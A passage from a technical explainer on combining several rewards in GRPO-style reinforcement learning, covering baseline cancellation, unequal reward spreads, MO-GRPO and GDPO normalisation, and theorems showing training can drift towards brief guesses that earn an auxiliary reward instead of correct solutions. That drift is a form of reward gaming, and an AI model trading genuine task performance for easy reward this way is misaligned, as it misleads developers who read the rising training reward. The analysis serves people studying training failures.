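Suppose the translation task has a third axis, politeness, scored from 0 to 2. Early in training, all four responses score 2 for politeness. Later they all score 0, while their other scores are unchanged. The totals fall from 5, 4, 4 and 3 to 3, 2, 2 and 1. The mean also falls by 2, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 both times.

Dropping the division does not help, because subtracting the baseline has already removed the decline. Bay and Yearick point out that Dr. GRPO and DAPO both still subtract a baseline, so neither avoids the problem.

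Nor does computing the advantages axis by axis. Every response in the later group has the same politeness score, so the deviation on that axis is zero for all of them. The result is the same when the scores vary. If politeness fell from 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1 to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the deviations would be 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5 in both groups. Ichihara and colleagues supply the general identity in their proof that MO-GRPO is insensitive to the units of each reward. If every score $R$ on one axis becomes $aR+b$, with $a$ positive, then

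$$\frac{(aR+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}$$

They present this as a strength, and it is one when only the units change. But normalisation also cancels a real decline in the responses, such as a one-point fall in every score on the axis ($b=-1$) or a halving of every score ($a=0.5$). Keeping a separate advantage for each axis therefore does not protect an axis that has declined evenly across the group.

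The underlying limitation, described in *CoRPO* (2025), is that the group mean shows only how a response scores relative to the others in its sample, not whether it meets an absolute standard of correctness. If four translations score 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 for accuracy on the scale of 0 to 2, all four are bad, but the first still gets an advantage of 1.41.

Keeping the baseline fixed at the early average total would not help the policy recover politeness, however. All or most of the later responses would get negative advantages, and the update would make them less likely. But these extra pushes cancel when averaged over many samples, because subtracting any constant from the reward leaves the average update unchanged. To recover politeness, the policy needs a polite response in the sample to compare with the others.

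Such responses become scarcer as performance on the axis declines. If a prompt's chance of success fell as far as average accuracy did in the maths run by Yuan and colleagues (from 0.258 to 0.090), the share of sixteen-response groups with no correct answer would rise from about 1 per cent to 22 per cent. If the chance of success fell to 1 per cent, the share would be 85 per cent. Most groups would then have a correctness reward of zero for every response, and only the other axes could influence the update from those groups.

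Kassenaar and colleagues met the same problem in another form. Their model begins each response by choosing one of three modes: answering as quickly as possible, reasoning briefly or reasoning at length. They wanted to keep all three in use, but when every response in a group chooses the same mode, any bonus or penalty attached to that mode cancels with the mean. Their solution was to add the correction after the subtraction:

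$$A_i + \beta_{\text{bal}}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - f\right)$$

Here $f$ is the share of freely sampled responses that chose the same mode as response $i$, and $\beta_{\text{bal}}$ sets the strength of the correction. If all chose one mode, $f$ is 1 and the correction is $-\tfrac{2}{3}\beta_{\text{bal}}$, which remains because nothing is subtracted afterwards. Negative corrections apply only to wrong answers, and positive ones only to right answers. The approach works because the designers know the target, an even split between modes. For an axis such as politeness, they would need to specify an acceptable level in advance.

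### What separate reward curves would show

The scores on each axis exist before the software adds them, so a person can still look at them separately. A plot of average politeness over training would show the fall from 2 to 0, although neither the scalar advantage nor the politeness advantage reflects it. Plots of accuracy and readability would likewise show a trade between the two that leaves the total flat.

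Separate curves also don't show which rewards each response earned, because they plot averages. Suppose two groups of four responses receive yes-or-no rewards for correctness and brevity. In the first group, two responses are correct but long, and two are brief but wrong. In the second, two responses are both correct and brief, and two are neither. Both groups average 0.5 on each axis, so their curves would be identical.

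The totals, however, are 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the first group and 2, 2, 0 and 0 in the second. GRPO's advantages are all zero in the first group and ±1 in the second, where the update favours the responses that earn both rewards. The update therefore depends on a difference that the separate averages don't show. Plotting the spread of the total would show it, since the spread is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second.

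## Under what conditions does the update raise one reward and lower another?

An update raises the reward on an axis if the responses it favours score above average on that axis, and lowers it if they score below average. Two common causes can make a reward fall. The axes may have unequal spreads, so the axis with the widest spread largely determines which responses get a positive advantage. Or one reward may be harder to earn than another, so the policy can raise its total reward by letting the harder one fall.

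### How reweighting responses moves an axis

Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\tau A}$, where $A$ is the response's advantage and $\tau$ is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The natural policy gradient, which measures its steps by how far the probabilities move, makes exactly this update when the policy has a separate parameter for every response. *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) credits the result to Agarwal and colleagues, and *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same rule along with its older name, multiplicative weights updates.

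The average score on axis $k$ then changes by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_k e^{\tau A}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tau A}]}-\mathbb{E}[r_k]=\frac{\text{Cov}(r_k,e^{\tau A})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tau A}]}\approx\tau\,\text{Cov}(r_k,A)$$

where the averages and covariances are over the old policy's responses. The first equality is exact, and *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) uses the same identity to prove that a related update never lowers the expected reward. The approximation replaces $e^{\tau A}$ with $1+\tau A$. For a small step, then, each axis moves in proportion to its covariance with the advantage.

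In the translation group, responses A to D had advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Accuracy and readability both have a covariance of 0.35 with these advantages, so a step of 0.1 should raise each by about 0.035. The full reweighting raises accuracy from 1.25 to 1.287 and readability from 0.75 to 0.784.

The total reward's covariance with the advantage equals the total's standard deviation, which is never negative. Because the total is the sum of the weighted axes, the weighted axes' covariances with the advantage add up to that standard deviation. The update therefore raises at least one axis whenever the totals differ, but it can lower the others.

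In practice, GRPO follows the ordinary gradient. When each response has its own adjustable parameter, this gradient also multiplies the push on a response by its current probability, so common responses count for more than they do in the covariance. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) models training as a reweighting of a few solution strategies and finds, in simulations of that model, that GRPO is very close to some exponential reweighting. This gives some support for treating the change as an exponential reweighting, but the model is small and very different from a real network. The covariance is best read as the direction in which training tends to push the reward on an axis, though any single step may differ.

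### Unequal spread

Ichihara and colleagues work out this pressure for GRPO in Theorem 1 of the MO-GRPO paper. Write $R_i$ for the score on axis $i$ including its weight, $\sigma_i$ for its spread, and $\sigma$ for the spread of the total. Then

$$\text{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i^2+X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},\qquad X_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\text{Cov}(R_i,R_j)$$

The proof follows from the definition of the advantage, which is the total minus its mean, divided by $\sigma$. The covariance of $R_i$ with the advantage is therefore its covariance with the total, divided by $\sigma$. The covariance with the total is $\sigma_i^2$ from $R_i$ itself plus $X_i$ from all the other axes. Since the advantage has a standard deviation of 1, dividing its covariance with $R_i$ by $\sigma_i$ gives the correlation. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group. In a finite group, the same formula holds with the group's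 own variances and covariances, which vary between groups.

Ichihara and colleagues describe the result in words as the ratio of the axis's spread to the total's spread. This holds only when $X_i$ is zero. The covariances matter because without them no axis could have a negative correlation with the advantage.

For two axes whose correlation with each other is $c$, the formula becomes

$$\text{Corr}(R_1,A)=\frac{\sigma_1+c\,\sigma_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}}$$

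The denominator is positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. The update pushes against axis 1 exactly when

$$c<-\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}$$

A correlation cannot go below −1, so with two axes only the one with the smaller spread can be pushed down. With spreads of 1 and 5, the threshold is −0.2:

| Correlation between the axes | Axis 1 with advantage | Axis 2 with advantage |
|---|---|---|
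| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| −0.2 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 |

In the last row, a small step of $\tau$ lowers axis 1 by about $0.33\tau$ and raises axis 2 by about $4.91\tau$. The total rises by $4.58\tau$, so the training reward shows no sign of a problem.

The second row is a milder problem. Ichihara and colleagues simulate this case with two independent rewards of spread 1 and 5, and find that the second dominates the advantage. They conclude that the agent has an incentive to maximise the second reward even if it loses the first. This slightly overstates the problem for independent rewards, because axis 1's correlation of 0.20 with the advantage means that it still improves, just slowly. In a group of sixteen drawn from these distributions, the sample covariance of axis 1 with the advantage is negative more than a fifth of the time, so some individual updates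 push axis 1 down. Over many groups, the upward pushes outweigh these, so a sustained decline requires the rewards to conflict.

How strong the conflict must be depends on the scorers, and for some common ones a weak conflict is enough. For English-to-Japanese translations by three models, Ichihara and colleagues report spreads of 0.05 to 0.09 for BLEURT, a learned score of translation quality, and 0.13 to 0.23 for jReadability, a readability score. These put the threshold for BLEURT between about −0.29 and −0.45, depending on the model and type of text. For Chinese they used a different readability score, TRank, whose spreads were roughly 1 to 1.5 outside the news texts. That puts the threshold between −0.04 and −0.09, so almost any conflict would be enough. But these spreads are across translations of many different sentences, and the spread among several translations of one sentence could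 be quite different. In the Japanese training run where they tracked it, the correlation between BLEURT and jReadability was negative but far from −1, so it may or may not have passed the threshold.

With three or more axes, the reward on one axis falls when the sum of its covariances with the others is negative and larger in magnitude than its own variance. This can happen even to the axis with the largest standard deviation. For example, if that axis has a standard deviation of 1, and two others each have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a correlation of −0.7 with it, its covariances total −1.12, which outweighs its variance of 1.

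Changing the final division does not help with this. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same positive number leaves all the correlations unchanged, and a further theorem by Ichihara and colleagues gives the same formula for Dr. GRPO. The same limit applies to a more recent method, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026). They give an example of four responses and three rewards, where the third reward accounts for 91.1 per cent of the total's variance. The first two rewards agree closely with each other, but by the formula above each has a correlation of only 0.31 with the advantage, against 0.98 for the third. Their method replaces the covariances in GRPO's denominator with correlations, so that the large reward no longer dominates it. The numerator stays the same, as they point out, and so do the relative weights of the rewards. The method can therefore change how much one prompt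 counts compared with another, but not which axes the update favours within a group.

Changing the weights helps, because the spreads in the formula include them. Multiplying the weight of axis 1 by five would make the two spreads equal and move the threshold to −1. MO-GRPO equalises the spreads automatically by normalising each axis.

### Unequal difficulty

Equal spreads would not remove the second problem. The earlier choice between a brief guess and a proper solution comes from a model by Li and colleagues that covers any primary and auxiliary reward, here correctness and brevity. The guess is the auxiliary-favouring action $a_1$, and the attempt at a proper solution is the primary-favouring action $a_2$. A third action, $a_0$, earns neither reward.

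The outcomes depend on two parameters. The *compatibility* $\eta$ is the chance that a response earns both rewards, and it is the same for $a_1$ and $a_2$. The *primary success rate* $\rho$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, given that it doesn't earn both rewards. A rule $f$ combines the primary and auxiliary rewards, in that order, into one number.

| Outcome | Chance under $a_1$ | Chance under $a_2$ | Combined reward |
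|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | $\eta$ | $\eta$ | $f(1,1)$ |
| Auxiliary only | $1-\eta$ | 0 | $f(0,1)$ |
| Primary only | 0 | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | $f(1,0)$ |
| Neither | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ | $f(0,0)$ |

The rule is *symmetric* if swapping the two rewards never changes the result, so $f(1,0)=f(0,1)$. A plain sum, an average and a maximum are symmetric.

The expected gap between the two actions follows from the table. With probability $\eta$ both earn $f(1,1)$, which cancels. Otherwise the guess earns $f(0,1)$ for certain. The attempt earns the same amount with probability $\rho$, and $f(0,0)$ with probability $1-\rho$. So the guess is ahead only in the cases where the attempt fails:

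$$\mathbb{E}_{a_1}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{a_2}[f]=(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\bigl(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\bigr)$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and a plain sum, the gap is $0.9\times0.1\times1=0.09$, which is the difference between the averages of 1.10 and 1.01 given earlier. An attempt that succeeds nine times in ten therefore earns less reward on average than a guess that is always brief.

Li and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that GRPO's averaged updates drive the probability of $a_1$ to 1 from any starting policy, including one that strongly favors attempts. The theorem assumes that the rule is symmetric, that its output never falls when a response earns an additional reward, and that its output is higher for one reward than for none. It also assumes that $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1.

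GRPO learns from normalised advantages, so a higher expected reward does not by itself prove that the guess displaces the attempt. The proof first shows that raising one response's reward, with the others held fixed, never lowers its advantage. It then pairs up the random outcomes of the two actions so that the guess always earns at least as much as the attempt. The guess therefore has the higher average advantage, whatever the rest of the group is. The average advantage over the whole policy is zero, so the useless action must have a negative average advantage and the guess a positive one. The probability of the useless action goes to zero, and after that the guess displaces the attempt.

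Because the stages come in this order, a short run could stop while everything is still improving. Li and colleagues computed the path from a policy that takes the useless action half the time, guesses 5 per cent of the time and attempts 45 per cent of the time. Attempts became more common at first because both attempts and guesses did better than the useless action, and attempts started out nine times as common as guesses. If the designers value correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, the true reward rises during this phase and then falls as guesses take over. GRPO needed 10,235 iterations to reach 99 per cent guesses, and Dr. GRPO needed 22,445 with the same step size.

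The sign condition for unequal spreads gives the same answer here, but only when applied to each action's average rewards. Suppose the policy guesses half the time and attempts half the time. Across individual responses, correctness and brevity correlate with the advantage at 0.38 and 0.37, which suggests that both will rise. But that calculation treats successful and failed attempts as separate options, and in the model the policy can only choose whether to attempt. Guessing averages 0.10 for correctness and 1 for brevity, while attempting averages 0.91 and 0.10. Correctness has the smaller spread (0.405 against 0.45), and because the two actions trade one reward for the other, the correlation between the rewards is −1. This is below the threshold of −0.405/0.45, or −0.9, so correctness falls.

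In general, the ratio of the two spreads is $\rho$, so correctness falls whenever $\rho$ is below 1, which matches the theorem. Covariances measured on a group of sampled responses can therefore be misleading when success depends partly on chance.

### How much the theorem's assumptions matter

The policy here has only three actions, while a real model can produce a vast range of responses, some of which may be both short and correct. If the policy had a fourth action that was always brief and correct 60 per cent of the time, its total reward would average 1.6, and a plain sum would favour it over both the guess and the attempt. The theorem excludes this case by giving both actions the same chance $\eta$ of earning both rewards and by keeping $\eta$ and $\rho$ fixed. In practice, training can improve a model's ability to solve problems, and is usually meant to. An improvement in $\rho$ narrows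 the gap, but the gap stays positive as long as attempts sometimes fail.

The model also assumes that the guess is certain to earn the auxiliary reward. If the guess earned it only with probability $q$ in the cases without joint success, the factor $1-\rho$ in the gap would become $q-\rho$. With $q=0.8$ and $\rho=0.9$, this factor is negative, so the update would favor attempts. The result therefore depends on which reward is more reliable. The assumption is reasonable for brevity and formatting, which are close to certain once a model has learned them, but less obviously so for a reward such as a learned style score.

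The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for each action on one prompt, and what it learns there has no effect on other prompts. Language models share their parameters across all prompts. Liu shows that no prompt's success rate ever falls if every prompt has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient. But if prompts share strategies, and each strategy is the only one that solves certain prompts, Liu finds that every update that raises average success lowers success on some prompt. Liu considers a single correctness reward, but a habit such as guessing could spread between prompts in the same way.

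For a symmetric rule, sharing is unlikely to help the attempts. The gap has the same sign on every prompt where $\rho$ and $\eta$ are below 1, so averaging over prompts cannot reverse it, at least for the exact policy gradient. Sharing matters more when the weights are unequal.

The theorem describes the expected update at each step, whereas real training estimates the update from a few random samples. If the policy guesses 1 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight contain a guess, so a real run may take a while to start reinforcing guesses. Li and colleagues tested training with sampled groups, and all 300 runs moved towards the auxiliary action. But they used $\rho=1$, where the theorem doesn't apply and the more common action wins, and they started with the auxiliary action ahead. The test shows that sampled runs still move in the direction the averaged update predicts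 in an easy case, but it is weak evidence about a policy that starts out preferring attempts.

The averaged path can also be extremely slow. With $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.8$, it took a million iterations to reach 99 per cent guesses from a start that favours attempts over guesses. Step sizes in the model do not translate directly into training steps for a network, but a guarantee about the limit is of little practical use if training ends long before the path gets close to it.

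**No KL penalty.** A penalty for drifting from the reference model stops the policy from reaching 100 per cent guesses. If training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(a_1)}{\pi(a_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_2)}\,e^{0.09/\beta}$$

in the worked example. Suppose the reference model makes one guess for every nine attempts. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the exponential is 9.5 and the policy ends up guessing about half the time. With $\beta=0.01$ it makes 900 guesses for every attempt. With $\beta=1$ it hardly changes its preference, but it hardly gives up the useless action either. (This ignores GRPO's rescaling of the rewards, which changes the effective strength of the penalty.) Li and colleagues' brevity runs fit this pattern, since a penalty weight of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse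 and a weight of 1 stopped the model from learning. So the missing penalty is probably not what drives the result, given that many developers now use a very small penalty or none.

### What the theorem covers when each axis is normalised separately

Li and colleagues state in their appendix that the proof covers Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient, but not MO-GRPO. The proof requires the advantage to depend only on the combined reward. Under MO-GRPO, a response that earns only the primary reward and one that earns only the auxiliary reward can get different advantages in the same group, depending on which reward is rarer.

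The results for MO-GRPO are mostly numerical. With $\rho=0.9$ and groups of eight, a policy that nearly always attempts is unstable if $\eta$ is below 0.18, and guesses take over. Above 0.18, the outcome depends on the starting policy. With $\eta=0.2$, MO-GRPO kept to attempts from the same starting policy as before, with 45 per cent attempts and 5 per cent guesses, but switched to guessing from a start with 50 per cent attempts and 20 per cent guesses. GRPO ends in guessing from either start.

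The reason is clearest in a very large group where one response is a guess and the rest are attempts. With $\eta=0.1$, 91 per cent of the group is correct and the guess rarely is, which lowers its advantage by 2.83. But only 10 per cent of the group is brief, so the guess's brevity raises its advantage by 3.00. The sum is 0.17, and guessing spreads. With $\eta=0.2$, brevity is less rare and adds only 2.00, while the correctness axis subtracts 2.65. The sum is −0.65, and guessing dies out. GRPO would give the guess a small positive advantage in both cases, about 0.21 and 0.16.

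Separate normalisation can therefore protect the primary reward in this model, but only if attempts already earn the auxiliary reward fairly often and rarely fail. The threshold on $\eta$ rises quickly as attempts become less reliable, from 0.09 at $\rho=0.95$ to 0.49 at $\rho=0.8$. For $\rho$ of 0.75 or less, guesses could invade at every compatibility up to 0.6. Where MO-GRPO failed to protect the attempts, guesses could take over faster than under GRPO. At $\eta=0.1$, they reached 99 per cent after 7,186 iterations with MO-GRPO, compared with 10,235 with GRPO.

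### Why lowering a weight may only delay the outcome

The obvious response is to give the auxiliary reward less weight. This makes the rule asymmetric, so the theorem no longer applies. Let $w_P$ and $w_A$ be the two training weights. Ignoring joint successes, an attempt earns $\rho w_P$ on average and a guess earns $w_A$. Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient therefore favor attempts whenever $w_A/w_P < \rho$.

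GRPO behaves differently because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues computed the largest auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, for which attempts still win. They used groups of eight and assumed that no response can earn both rewards:

| $\rho$ | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting with 85% attempts | GRPO, starting with 60% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
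| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and a 0 means that even a thousandth of the primary weight was too much. On easy prompts, larger auxiliary weights are safe with GRPO than with Dr. GRPO, but on hard prompts GRPO can leave no safe weight. This happened from both starting points when $\rho$ was 0.2 or less.

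The update raises one reward and lowers another when no response in the group is correct. Suppose a group of eight contains one brief guess and seven failed attempts. The guess's advantage is 2.65 whether the auxiliary weight is 0.1 or 0.01, because GRPO's advantages do not depend on the scale of the rewards. The weight only has an effect in groups that also contain a correct answer.

Here is what that does to a mixture of prompts that share one habit. Suppose attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time on easy prompts and 5 per cent of the time on hard ones, no response earns both rewards, and the primary weight is 1. The policy nearly always attempts. The table gives the average advantage of a single guess in a group of eight:

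| Method and auxiliary weight | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Share of hard prompts above which guessing spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 0.1 | −2.03 | 1.80 | 53% |
| GRPO, 0.01 | −2.09 | 1.73 | 55% |
| Dr. GRPO, 0.1 | −0.70 | 0.04 | 94% |
| Dr. GRPO, 0.01 | −0.78 | −0.04 | Never |

Cutting the auxiliary weight tenfold barely changes GRPO's behaviour. If 60 per cent of the prompts are hard, guessing spreads with either weight, and the model stops solving easy problems that it used to get right nine times in ten. The lower weight slightly weakens the push towards guessing, so the shift happens later. Under Dr. GRPO, the lower weight reduces the auxiliary reward's influence as intended.

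Once guessing starts to spread, it also reinforces itself, because more groups contain no correct answer. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar problem in their maths model, which learned format and length first and then had few correct answers to learn from.

Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that weighting the auxiliary reward sometimes prevents a takeover, but not reliably. When they rewarded negative answers, every auxiliary weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to a takeover in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, while a weight of 0.1 prevented it in a model with four billion. The larger model solved more problems when trained on correctness alone, so it may have had fewer groups without a correct answer. But the same weight did not prevent a takeover in the larger model when the auxiliary reward was for brevity.

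## What changes when each reward is normalised separately?

Under GRPO, the axis with the widest spread of rewards has the most influence on which responses gain probability. Designers can correct this by hand, but only if they find a suitable weight for every axis. Two methods correct it automatically by normalising each axis's rewards within the group before adding them together. Ichihara and colleagues introduced MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO) in September 2025. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which then normalises again across the batch.

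### MO-GRPO and GDPO step by step

Both methods sample and score a group of responses exactly as GRPO does. Then, for each axis $k$, they subtract the group's mean on that axis and divide by the group's spread on it:

$$A_{k,i}=\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

MO-GRPO adds these normalised scores and uses the sum as the advantage of response $i$. The rest of the update stays the same. As in GRPO, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so if all the responses score the same on an axis, that axis contributes nothing for that prompt.

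Here is the calculation for the four translations used earlier:

| Response | Accuracy | Readability | Accuracy, normalised | Readability, normalised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | −1.51 | 1.51 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.90 | −1.21 |

GRPO's advantages for this group were 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so only the size has changed. The accurate translation B still ties with the inaccurate translation C.

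GDPO multiplies each normalised score by a weight before adding: $A_i=w_1A_{1,i}+\dots+w_dA_{d,i}$. It then subtracts the mean advantage across all responses in the batch and divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean changes nothing in principle, because the advantages in each group already sum to zero. The division keeps the advantages on the same scale when a developer adds another reward. Without it, with weights of 1 and uncorrelated axes, their standard deviation would be 1.41 for two axes and 2 for four. Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without this batch normalisation.

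The batch division divides every response's advantage by the same number, so it doesn't change how the responses to a prompt rank or how much one prompt counts against another. But it makes the size of the update depend on the rest of the batch. If three quarters of the groups have no variation on any axis, the batch's standard deviation halves and the advantages in the remaining groups double.

### The correlation with each axis

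Ichihara and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the correlation between the score on axis $i$ and the MO-GRPO advantage:

$$\text{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{1+Z_i}{\sqrt{K+Y}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of axes, $Z_i$ is the sum of axis $i$'s correlations with the other axes, and $Y$ is the sum of all the $Z_i$. The proof uses the fact that each normalised axis has a variance of 1, so its covariance with the sum of the axes is 1 from itself plus $Z_i$ from the others. Adding these covariances over all axes gives the variance of the sum, $K+Y$. The theorem assumes an infinitely large group, but the formula also holds in a finite group if it uses the group's own correlations and counts only the axes that vary.

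The spreads have dropped out of the formula. If the axes are uncorrelated, every axis has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$. With two axes whose correlation with each other is $c$, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{Corr}(R_1,A)=\text{Corr}(R_2,A)=\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

This is never negative. It reaches zero only when $c=-1$, in which case every advantage is zero. The table compares it with GRPO when the two axes have spreads of 1 and 5:

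| Correlation between the axes | GRPO, axis 1 | GRPO, axis 2 | MO-GRPO, either axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | −0.33 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| −0.9 | −0.85 | 0.99 | 0.22 |

With two equally weighted axes, a small reweighting of the sampled responses cannot lower the average score on either axis. This improves on GRPO and removes the unequal-spread problem for two axes.

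Normalising each axis separately also stops tiny differences in total reward from producing large advantages when two axes conflict. In an earlier example, accuracy and readability cancelled almost exactly, and GRPO gave the first response an advantage of 1.73 because its total was 0.01 higher than the others. MO-GRPO divides by each axis's own spread, which is about 0.3, rather than the tiny spread of the total, so no advantage in that group is larger than 0.015 in either direction.

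The guarantee covers only equal weights. With unequal weights, the update pushes against axis 1 when $c<-w_1/w_2$, the same condition as for GRPO but with weights in place of spreads. This is less worrying than in GRPO because designers choose the weights. The guarantee also applies to individual responses, whereas a policy may only be able to choose between types of response with uncertain results. For this reason, MO-GRPO could still favour brief guesses over proper attempts in the model by Li and colleagues.

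### Why the units of a reward stop mattering

Suppose one response scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two axes, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. The first has the higher total, 1.2 against 1.1. If the second axis were scored out of 2 instead of 1, the totals would be 1.5 and 1.7, and GRPO would prefer the second response. Ichihara and colleagues prove in Proposition 2 that rescaling can always reverse the preference when each response scores higher than the other on one axis. In this example, the preference reverses once the second axis is stretched by more than a third relative to the first.

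MO-GRPO's ranking cannot change in this way because normalising cancels any change of units (Proposition 1). This is useful when one of the rewards comes from a neural network, whose scores may have no natural unit.

Weighting a raw reward also has no effect, because the division removes the weight. GDPO therefore applies its weights after normalising. MO-GRPO as published has no weights, and Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a problem when one axis matters more than another, as with safety and style, or when one reward model is less reliable.

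### The result is still one number

Written out in full, the advantage before any batch normalisation is

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,(r_{k,i}-\mu_k)$$

For any single group, normalising each reward separately gives the same result as Dr. GRPO with a weight of $w_k/\sigma_k$ on each axis. These *effective weights* depend on how much each reward varies within the group, so the rate at which training trades accuracy for readability changes from prompt to prompt.

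With yes-or-no rewards, the variation is modest. In groups of eight, two equally weighted axes can exchange at any rate between about 0.66 and 1.51. Finely graded scores have no such limit:

| Response | Accuracy | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.02 | −1.01 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 | −0.99 | 0.34 |

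The four translations are almost equally readable, but two are accurate and two are not. GRPO correctly favours the accurate ones. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its spread, which is 1 for accuracy and only 0.011 for readability, so one point of readability counts as much as 89 points of accuracy. As a result, it makes one of the accurate translations less likely and one of the inaccurate ones more likely. Accuracy still correlates positively with the advantage (0.23), as the theorem requires, but the update depends heavily on differences in readability that may well be noise.

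Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rarer rewards a higher score. If one response in eight earns a yes-or-no reward, its normalised score is 2.65, whether the reward is for a correct answer or a polite greeting. If four in eight earn it, each scores 1. Suppose that in a group of eight, four responses are correct but not polite, one is polite but wrong, and the rest are neither. With equal weights, each correct response has an advantage of 0.62 and the polite wrong one has 1.65. GRPO would give all five the same advantage. The effect helps when correctness is the rare reward, because a single correct answer among many polite ones then gets the largest advantage.

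Dividing each reward by its spread may partly explain why weights can have less effect than designers expect. Liu and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters to give accurate, short answers. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often answers ran too long. On AIME, a set of competition problems, only a weight of 0.25 clearly made a difference. If 15 of 16 responses in a group are short enough, the spread of the length reward is 0.24, so a weight of 0.5 becomes an effective weight of 2.07. A correctness reward with a weight of 1 has an effective weight of 2 when half the group is right, so dividing by the spread has cancelled the lower length weight. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they saw the same insensitivity under GRPO. They attribute it to length being much easier to learn than correctness.

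*Two is better than one* (2026) takes the opposite view of weights, concluding that separate normalisation removes an implicit reweighting and lets the chosen weights control the mix as intended. It compares the two ways of combining rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using one signal for the model's certainty about its own answers and another that includes format. With a plain combination, accuracy peaked early and then drifted down, while with separate normalisation it held its peak, reaching 73.0 per cent on the school maths benchmark GSM8K.

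Whether separate normalisation is right depends on what the designers intend the weights to mean. If equal weights mean that each axis should have equal influence on every prompt, separate normalisation achieves this, at least for two axes. If they mean that a point of accuracy is worth a point of readability, it does not preserve that trade-off. Point-for-point weighting seems more appropriate for a safety or correctness score with a meaningful scale, and equal influence for a learned score without one.

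One way to stop the exchange rate from varying is to estimate each axis's mean and spread once, before training, and keep them fixed. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation and saw no reward hacking. MO-GRPO did slightly better, but they conclude that what matters is giving each reward a reasonable scale rather than normalising within every group. Fixed scales would also have avoided the error in the table above, as long as the usual spread of readability is much larger than 0.011.

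The drawbacks are the extra pass over the data and the variation in scores between kinds of text. For one model's Chinese translations, the average score on the TRank readability measure was −0.66 for news and −2.65 for social media, and Ichihara and colleagues say such differences make learning unstable. A trainer could keep the fixed spread but subtract each group's own mean. This would correct for differences in the averages but not in the spreads.

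### Trades that cancel

In GDPO's three-response example, the rewards are (1,1,0) on one axis and (0,0,1) on the other. Normalising each axis separately gives every response two scores that sum to zero. Normalising these sums across the batch afterwards cannot restore the differences between the responses.

The cancellation happens in more cases under separate normalisation than under GRPO. Suppose the scores on the first axis are 2, 2 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0, while those on the second stay at 0, 0 and 1. The totals are now 2, 2 and 1, so GRPO favours the first two responses, with advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. MO-GRPO normalises the scores to (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which sum to zero for every response. With equal weights, this happens whenever two axes are perfectly negatively correlated, even if the scores vary much more on one axis than on the other. Neither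 axis gets worse, but the update also misses a clear improvement. Unequal weights solve the problem in GDPO, because the update then favours the axis with the higher weight.

Separate normalisation generally breaks ties between responses with equal totals, as *BalCapRL* shows, but this is useful only if the better response gets the higher advantage. If translation D had scored 1 for readability instead of 0, the spread on that axis would have fallen from 0.83 to 0.71, and translations B and C would no longer have tied. B's advantage would have been −0.51 and C's −0.09, so the update would have favoured C, the inaccurate translation. B and C are the same in both cases, so their order depends on D's readability, which has no bearing on which of them is better.

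### With three axes, one can still fall

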